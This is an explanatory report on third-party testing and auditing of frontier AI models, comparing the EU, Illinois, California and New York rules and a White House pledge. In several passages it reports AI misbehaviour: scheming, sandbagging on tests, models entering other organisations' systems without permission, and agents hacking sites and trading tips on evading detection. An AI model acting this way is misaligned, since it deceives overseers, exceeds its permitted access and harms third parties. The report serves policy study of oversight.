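# Who should test frontier AI models for dangerous risks: outside assessors, developers or regulators

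## What third-party and independent testing mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Governments are now deciding whether that is enough. Some people want the law to require an assessment by an outside organisation. Others want outside assessment to stay voluntary. A third group would leave testing to the company's own staff, under a regulator with the power to demand information and order changes. The three groups differ on principle, but they also disagree about whether outsiders find what developers miss, whether giving them access endangers the model or the company's secrets, and whether there are enough competent testers to avoid long delays.

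People make this debate harder to follow by using "third-party" and "independent" interchangeably, and "testing" for several quite different jobs.

### What a risk assessment contains

A test score alone is not enough to judge whether a model is safe to release. The developer needs capability tests to find out what the model can do. It also has to find out whether its safeguards (filters, monitoring, security controls) work when somebody tries to defeat them. Someone then has to judge from both sets of results how much risk remains.

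Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, is a worked example. It covers all of the company's models, including those that only its staff use. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's tests showed that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, knew a great deal of biology and chemistry. To counter the risk, Anthropic uses classifiers to screen use of the model in real time, manually vets users exempt from the screening, and has controls against theft of the model. It also pays outsiders bounties for finding ways past the classifiers. It judged the remaining risk to be "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, which would take a better-resourced group to make, it judged the risk to be low, with substantial uncertainty.

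No formula derives the third step from the first two. For the last question, Anthropic estimates both how much risk its own models add to what other developers' models already pose, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The answers also change over time. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals that nobody intended) from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

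Most of this work concerns four risks. Two, biological weapons and cyberattacks, involve people misusing a model. The third is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot correct it. Testers look in particular for "scheming", where a model covertly pursues its own goal. The fourth is automated AI research, in which models would do the work of AI researchers and could speed up progress so much that neither companies nor governments keep up.

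Not every developer uses these four risk categories. The list in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) matches them closely, but Anthropic's February report had no separate chapter on cyberattack. It had two chapters on chemical and biological weapons, one on automated research and one on sabotage by the model itself. When a company rates all its risks as low, that rating covers only the risks it chose to assess.

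### Evaluations, audits and reviews

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks a developer's claims, practices and controls against stated criteria, so it covers matters that testing a model cannot reveal, such as who approved a release and on what evidence.

The difference matters because an evaluation can be right about the model and wrong about the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe several ways this happens. A developer has many models at once, and the tester may examine the well-behaved public one while a riskier version runs internally. Or the tester examines the right model, and the developer then gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Their remedy is to audit the whole organisation, with deep access to non-public information, and by that standard they thought that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist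 at the start of 2026. (Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate models or promote auditing, so they have a stake in the remedy, though the failures they describe are real enough.)

The review of a risk report falls between the two. The outside reviewer may run no new tests, but reads the developer's written case, often along with confidential material, and decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

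METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has done several of these reviews. When METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report, it found that Anthropic had relied on weak evidence from a survey about use of the model. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the claim that the risk was very low. It accepted the claim because evidence that had arrived since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, supported it. A reviewer therefore judges both the conclusion and the argument for it, and a headline that reports only the judgment on the conclusion leaves out most of what the reviewer learned.

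One organisation may do all of these jobs within weeks. In September 2026 METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. On 20 October it published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Two days later it published an account of a safeguard test, a three-week attempt to break OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents. Earlier in the year, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot assessment that was closer in breadth to an audit. It covered the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

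### Outside the company, or independent of it

A third-party assessor belongs to an organisation separate from the developer and the developer's customers. An assessor is independent to the extent that the developer cannot influence its funding, staff, methods and conclusions. An assessor can have either property without the other.

METR is about as financially independent of AI developers as assessors in this field get. It relies mainly on donations, refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, and has taken no funding from the companies themselves, although it does use free model access that they provide. Yet OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5 among the publications it reviewed before release. An assessor can take no money from a developer and still need its approval to publish, and whether it needs that approval may change from one contract to the next.

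There are degrees of separation inside the companies too. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) appeared with two reviews, one by Anthropic colleagues and one by METR. Anthropic let both METR and its own Stress-Testing Team read the passages it had cut from the public version, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). The two groups therefore differed in who employed them rather than in their access to the cut passages.

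| | Largely free of the developer's influence | Under the developer's influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the company** | A body that takes no money from the developer and needs no permission to publish. METR meets the first condition; the second depends on the engagement. | A firm that the developer chooses and pays, such as a contractor that tests an unreleased OpenAI model for a fee and submits its findings to OpenAI for approval. |
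| **Inside the company** | A team that reports to the board and does not answer to the people who build or sell the model. | The product team that tests its own model before launch. |

Brundage and colleagues do not accept the lower left cell as a substitute for the upper left. They grant that internal audit teams have some independence from product teams, but say it is too little to give outsiders credible assurance without other checks. Their objection is about whether the public can believe an internal team's findings. Such a team would not necessarily find fewer problems, and with better access it might well find more.

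Brundage and colleagues also doubt the usual reassurance that an assessor is independent because its fee does not depend on the result. An assessor paid a flat fee may still suspect that it will lose the next contract, or the chance to test the next model, if its report is harsh. An unpaid assessor has just as much reason to fear losing access, because the developer decides who can test its models. Other professions limit the danger by treating a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that assessors may find it hard to stay under that threshold in an industry with only a handful of possible clients.

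### What assessors get to see

With black-box access, an evaluator sends questions to a model and sees only its outputs. Grey-box access also shows part of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, some of its internal activity, or its "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access gives the evaluator full use of the model's weights and internals.

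People who agree on white-box access, the top category, may mean different things by it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, counts training data and development documents as part of white-box access. Brundage and colleagues put those materials in a separate class in their main scheme, "outside-the-box", along with staff records and "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful.

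Most evaluators get little more than black-box access, which seriously limits their testing. If a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging"), the only evidence may be in its chain of thought. OpenAI has said that it gave several organisations direct access to GPT-5's chain of thought for this reason. Two months later, Brundage and colleagues still described such access as rare, and said that the pilots were often short and sometimes consisted of sample transcripts.

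Developers say they hold back because model weights could be stolen and trade secrets could leak. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters and monitoring in the developer's own service, so theft removes much of the protection that the risk assessment relied on. Trade secrets are confidential methods and facts, such as training techniques, architecture and the use of computing power. A competitor who learns them gets a shortcut, but still has to find the computers and build the model. Stolen weights endanger the public directly, while the main harm from leaked secrets is that the developer loses its lead. That loss is more worrying if the competitor is a hostile state.

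Model weights and trade secrets need different protection. An evaluator who only sends queries never holds the weights. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, could learn many trade secrets without having the means to copy a model. Locked-down computers help protect the weights, but nobody can make an evaluator forget a training method, so developers rely on contracts to keep such knowledge confidential. In excerpts that OpenAI has published from its agreements, the duty of confidentiality lasts two years for ordinary information and as long as the information remains secret for trade secrets.

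### Who the assessors are

The field is small. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put it at a few hundred full-time staff, concentrated in a handful of organisations:

- METR, the non-profit, measures how much AI agents can do without help and, more recently, whether anyone could detect and contain them if they misbehaved.
- Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission), tests models for scheming.
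- SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Irregular, a specialist firm, concentrates on cybersecurity.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also a government body but with far fewer resources, tests models under voluntary agreements and has focused on national security since 2025.
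- Accounting and law firms appear in the paper only as potential providers, though conventional security auditors already check some developers' ordinary information security.

In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor, had raised money from investors, and would build a product arm to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. It still evaluates developers' models, and some of the same developers could become its customers, since it wants companies at the frontier of agent development to be early users of its tools. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders, which may help. But auditors in other industries have to keep strict boundaries around this kind of overlap.

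### How OpenAI uses outside testers

In early 2024, the public record held only one recent case of outside evaluation before release, in which Google DeepMind gave the UK institute minimal access. By November 2025, OpenAI was describing three established forms of such evaluation.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own finding about a model's capability. Such teams evaluated GPT-5 on long unsupervised tasks, scheming and deception, planning laboratory work, and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, and the biology and cybersecurity teams tested it with and without its safeguards.

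In a methodology review, the company runs the experiments and outsiders review its methods and results. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. Someone could retrain the model to make it better at biology or hacking, so OpenAI did so itself to see how dangerous the result could get. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat such work. OpenAI instead spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers, changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations, and published its reasons for declining others. The arrangement is sensible, but the reviewers depend on the experiments that the company chose to run.

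In the last form, subject-matter experts probe the model. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to devise biological scenarios and try them from start to finish on a helpful-only model. The specialists scored how much the answers would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used these scores as one input to its own assessment.

All of these assessors work outside OpenAI, but their independence is more limited. Only the first form lets them choose the method as well as judge the results. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and never ties payment to the results. But it requires assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and approves their publications in advance, and the contract excerpts classify the assessor's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information.

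OpenAI also did not have to offer any of this. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, worked at the company until October 2024 and has since founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. In January, he told Fortune (2026) that developers "kind of write their own rules" and that nobody was forcing them to bring in outside experts.

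## What laws and pledges require

Neither the European Union nor any American state requires a developer to get an outsider's approval before releasing a frontier model. The EU's Code of Practice requires outside testing, but it binds only the companies that sign it and exempts them in two situations. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the auditor will check whether the company complies with the law rather than test the model. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but they face no stated penalty if they don't.

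### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

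Article 55 leaves open who does the testing. The Act's closest guidance is in Recital 114, which mentions adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals, which form a law's preamble, help courts interpret the law but impose no duties of their own, and this one allows either kind of testing. A developer can therefore comply by having its own staff do all the testing.

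*AI Audits*, a 2025 legal memo that favours outside auditing, reads the Act the same way. The only third-party audits that the Act explicitly requires are for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on what people use a system for. The Act has no equivalent requirement for general-purpose models.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies do it because the Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way to show that they comply with the Act. This gives them more legal certainty than using their own method, though *AI Audits* points out that adherence isn't conclusive proof of compliance. By September 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which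 contains the rules on outside evaluators. Meta announced in July that it would not sign.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to their own tests, as part of the risk assessment before release, unless an exemption applies. The commitment applies separately to each of the four systemic risks the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people. So a company may need outsiders to test a model's hacking ability but be exempt from outside testing of the model's knowledge of biology.

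One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer has to work through several conditions:

1. The reference model must have come through the Code's full risk assessment with its risk judged acceptable, or have been on the market before the Code appeared.
2. The developer must know the reference model well enough to compare the two. That is easy with its own models and hard with a competitor's.
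3. The new model must not open up a materially different route to harm, and must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks.
4. The developer must know of no other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that would be likely to raise the risk.

This sensibly spares a company from commissioning new tests for every smaller or cheaper version of a model. It should rarely cover a new flagship, because a flagship normally scores higher than its predecessor. The weakness is that the developer makes the comparison itself, and no one outside the company has to have tested the reference model.

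The other exemption is for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early and searched properly, for which the Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer may proceed without outside evaluators, but it must treat their absence as adding uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only a few hundred people work in the field, so a developer could truthfully claim this exemption.

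A developer could also invoke this exception less honestly, because it judges who is qualified. An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, technical skill at testing models, adequate information security, and a willingness to protect confidential information. These criteria are reasonable, but a company that wanted to could reject most candidates on at least one of them. The check on this is a reporting requirement in Measure 7.4, under which the developer's Model Report must include any available reports from outside evaluators or explain why there are none. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models and can also evaluate them itself.

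The Code is looser about what evaluators should be given. They should have "adequate" access, which may include the model's internal activity, the probabilities behind its outputs, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get adequate information, such as the model's specifications, relevant training data and earlier test results. They should have enough time as well, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases.

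Nearly every item on that list is qualified by "as appropriate", and what is appropriate depends on the risk, the method of testing and the security of the model. An evaluator testing whether a model is sandbagging has a strong argument for seeing its chain of thought, while one testing whether the public version will explain how to culture a pathogen may need only black-box access. The developer decides first what is appropriate, and the Code gives an evaluator who disagrees no right to insist. The Code is firmer about interference, and forbids the developer to store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission.

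After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and a version with minimal safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings.

### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Illinois is the only American state to have made outside audits compulsory for frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

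The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one. The audit requirement applies to developers of these models if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act does not cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are. A start-up with enormous investment but little revenue would be exempt from the audit.

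Each of these large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

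The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks and test its safeguards. The Act sets no minimum, so a developer could presumably write that it uses them very little. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. (Giving a model to an evaluator does not itself count as release.)

A developer must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must also list the staff involved, their conflicts of interest, and the methods and information they used, and the lead auditor must sign it.

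An Illinois auditor can do the job properly by confirming that the company wrote a framework covering the required topics and then followed it, even if the framework is poor. The auditor doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the developer is right that its models are safe, which is the question METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports address. The audit also doesn't have to come before any particular release, so a developer could launch a model in January and be audited in December.

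The Act has two firm rules on independence. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the next year. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban covers an auditor that also sells the developer consulting services. The Act also does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client.

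The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who know frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Standards for financial audits have developed over decades, but frontier AI auditing is so new that someone will have to write its standards before the first auditors can follow them.

The auditor is entitled to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The wording clearly covers documents, but whether it covers direct use of a model is debatable. To protect secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or even note-taking.

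Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify them. State officials can ask for access to the report, but also only "with redactions". The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but the audit provisions give nobody in government a clear right to read it.

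Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with revenue above $500 million, a first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so compliance will depend more on publicity than on the fines.

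A developer's one alternative to the Illinois audit is to comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rule must require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A voluntary pledge to the White House would be unlikely to qualify.

### How California and New York dropped their audits

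California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois took much of its own law from these two (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). All three laws rely on developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but only Illinois requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists this first among the differences between the three.

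| | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Revenue above which the fullest duties apply** | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| **Published safety framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Independent audit** | Every year | None | None |
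| **What happened to the audit proposal** | Enacted, with a start in 2028 | Drafts had an annual audit from 2030; legislators removed it in September 2025 | An early draft had an annual audit; the next version dropped it |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

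California's SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding bill than SB 53, would have required annual outside audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Drafts of SB 53 delayed the audit requirement until 2030. They specified the auditor's qualifications, gave the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary, and required that a summary be sent to the Attorney General within 30 days. An amendment of 2 September 2025 removed all these provisions, and Newsom signed the bill later that month.

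In New York, draft A6453-A required an annual third-party audit, a review of internal controls, and a certificate signed by the lead auditor. The next version, A6453-B, replaced these with disclosure requirements. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol, review it every year, report incidents within 72 hours, and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. Those records would have helped an outside evaluator only if the developer chose to give one access.

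*AI Audits* says legislators dropped the audits to make the bills easier to pass. The memo grants that laws without audits are simpler to implement and put trade secrets at less risk. But it objects that they rely on the developer's word and are enforced only after something has gone wrong, when regulators must work out what happened from poor records. Its evidence comes from other industries, such as car making before the diesel emissions scandal. Those cases make the worry reasonable, but they can't show how well an audit would work on a technology whose testing methods are still changing.

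Within a year of the memo, Illinois broke an apparent trend of removing audits. Its Act contains much of what New York had cut, including the review of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature.

The X Radio reported that legislators made concessions after Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others raised concerns, clarifying who could be an auditor, what the audit should contain and how to protect proprietary information. They also made clear that private citizens could not sue, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028. In the final text, the 2028 date applies to the framework and the audit.

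An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506 of 2025, was stricter in two ways. It would have required auditors to identify every place where a developer's safety protocol was too vague to tell whether the company had followed it, and it would have given the Attorney General access to the unredacted report. The Act's audit rules include neither provision. The omission of the first is unfortunate, because vague frameworks are the easiest to comply with.

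### The White House Accord

There is no comparable federal law. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Donald Trump opposes one and Congress is deadlocked. Instead, on 29 September 2026, Trump signed a two-page pledge with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI. The pledge is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the administration's new term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the European Code, did not sign the accord.

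The Accord followed a summer of embarrassing disclosures. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to put in place four layers of control:

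- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that independently assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

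Under the third commitment, each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The outsider assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". As in Illinois, the outsider reviews the company's own arrangements, and the standard is what the company intended. An accounting firm that checks records and a laboratory that attacks the safeguards would both satisfy this wording, although they would learn very different things.

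The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the timetable from the White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for its technical controls.
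- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies are to hire auditors a month or more before the minimum standards are due, which is odd because an auditor needs criteria to check against. The standards are also internal ones for the companies' controls, so they will not settle how to audit those controls. A company could still write a good contract in December and add the criteria later, or it could hire a firm quickly to meet the deadline and leave the scope undecided until both sides know what the controls will be.

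### What the Accord leaves open

As Stan points out, the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for the auditor to finish. A company that signs a contract on 31 December has kept its promise for the year, even if no report appears in 2027. The published wording also doesn't require a report to be made public, and the auditor's findings go to the board committee. Illinois at least requires an audit every year and publication within 30 days of the report's arrival.

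The Accord also doesn't define a qualified auditor or independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Her examples include a firm that reviews controls it helped design, and an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, published methods, and independent review of the assessors' work.

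As her article discloses, Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Rules on qualifications and accreditation would bring business to firms like hers and make it harder for newcomers to compete. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN shows the same interest in his Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), where he argues that a credible market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from cheaper, sloppier rivals.

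Their commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the remedies, but the gap is real, and anyone can confirm that the definitions are missing by reading two pages. Desai also concedes, against the interest of her own profession, that assurance professionals know about controls and evidence, technical evaluators know how models behave, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

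The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and carries no penalties, and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Until then, state law may provide the nearest thing to a sanction. Once the Illinois Act takes effect in January 2027, a frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. A company might therefore break the law by falsely claiming to have an independent auditor, but not by admitting that it never hired one.

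## The case for requiring outside assessment

The argument for a legal requirement starts with a conflict of interest. A frontier developer decides which dangers to test for, how hard to test, when to stop and how much to publish, and a bad result can delay a product worth billions of dollars. This can skew the outcome even if nobody lies, because risk assessment involves many judgment calls, such as how to count a missing answer in a survey, and a company in a hurry can make most of them in its own favour without noticing. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework", and think outsiders are right to be sceptical, given how self-assessment has gone in other industries.

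A developer would also suffer if its model caused a disaster, so it has some reason to test carefully. But other people would bear most of the harm, while the company would keep the revenue from an early release.

The same interest affects what a company discloses when something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about. Its agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to swap tips on evading restrictions and detection. One omission doesn't prove a motive, but the episode became known because outside researchers later found it.

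### Why publication and goodwill fall short

California and New York responded by requiring developers to publish more. Supporters of outside assessment think disclosure has limits, because developers have good reasons to keep some of the decisive facts secret. A list of the attacks that got past a model's safeguards is excellent evidence of how strong the safeguards are, but publishing it would help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the danger of helping malicious actors as one reason for bringing in evaluators, and the commercial sensitivity of information about training and computing power as the other.

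Someone the public trusts therefore has to read the material in confidence and report their conclusions, as financial auditors do with company accounts. An August 2026 opinion piece in Fortune supporting the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, also argues that insurers struggle to cover catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted outside assessment to use.

Voluntary assessment could meet this need if developers couldn't withdraw it, but at present they can. Brundage and colleagues note that access to non-public information usually depends on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting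 METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A law could stop developers from revoking an assessor's authority, but it would do much less about these social ties.

The last part of the argument is that competition discourages developers from volunteering for outside assessment. A developer that lets outsiders in spends staff time answering their questions, may have to delay a release, and gives its rivals unflattering findings to quote to customers. Rivals can avoid all of this by refusing assessment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". He committed his own company to closer outside scrutiny and called on governments to make its competitors do the same.

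*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also describes a "race to the top", in which competition pushes companies toward responsible practices. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. If this effect is as strong as he claims, the need for a law is weaker. But his evidence is his own recollection as an executive, and nobody has measured whether the effect is stronger than the pressure in the opposite direction.

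### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues say that in a serious audit, the auditor would check the developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. That is much more than the compliance check that Illinois will require.

The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security, and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. This range is wider than the four catastrophic risks that most frontier testing concentrates on, which makes the audit harder to staff. Someone who can judge whether a spy could steal a model is unlikely to know much about addiction. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia to get the expertise they need.

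Auditors would interview staff and see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of company decisions. They would choose their own measures of safety instead of merely confirming the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

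Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the paper grades them by "AI Assurance Level", or AAL:

- **AAL-1** is the best of what assessors already do. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, so that less depends on the company's word, and extends the assessment to risks from the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.
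- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction. The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and looks at the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** would allow the auditor to rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet technically or organisationally feasible. A developer could therefore pass the most demanding audit they recommend for now while hiding something serious. Their near-term design is a reasonable safeguard against wishful thinking inside a company, but it protects only partially against fraud.

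They also want audit findings to expire. A developer can change a model, or the software around it, within days of an audit, so each finding would state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer holds. Auditors would periodically review governance and other things that change slowly, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. This looks more like a permanent relationship than an annual visit, especially at the higher levels of assurance.

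Brundage and colleagues would encourage audits by writing them into government purchasing rules and by settling what insurers have to cover. None of their paper's eight recommended next steps is a law requiring every frontier developer to hire an auditor, so a developer that wanted neither government contracts nor insurance could still refuse.

### Anthropic's framework for legislation

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June and addressed mainly to the US federal government, proposes requiring outside assessment. The requirement would apply to developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover start-ups with enormous investment and little revenue, which the Illinois audit requirement does not cover.

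Each of these developers would have to test for the risks of biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and automated research, and publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and system cards (the documents developers publish about new models), access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions.

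The evaluator would then publish a review of whether the report gave enough information, how rigorous its reasoning was, and whether its redactions were appropriate. The review would also state any disagreement with the report's main claims, especially its rating of each risk. Apart from confidential information, evaluators could publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated them. OpenAI's practice of approving its assessors' publications in advance would be hard to reconcile with that freedom.

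Anthropic is less definite about where good evaluators will come from. It wants government standards for them and suggests "exploring" a licensing system. To keep evaluators from depending on the companies they assess, it proposes that the government pay them or that developers pay into a common fund. Evaluators would also have to certify their independence and might have to wait before taking a job at a developer.

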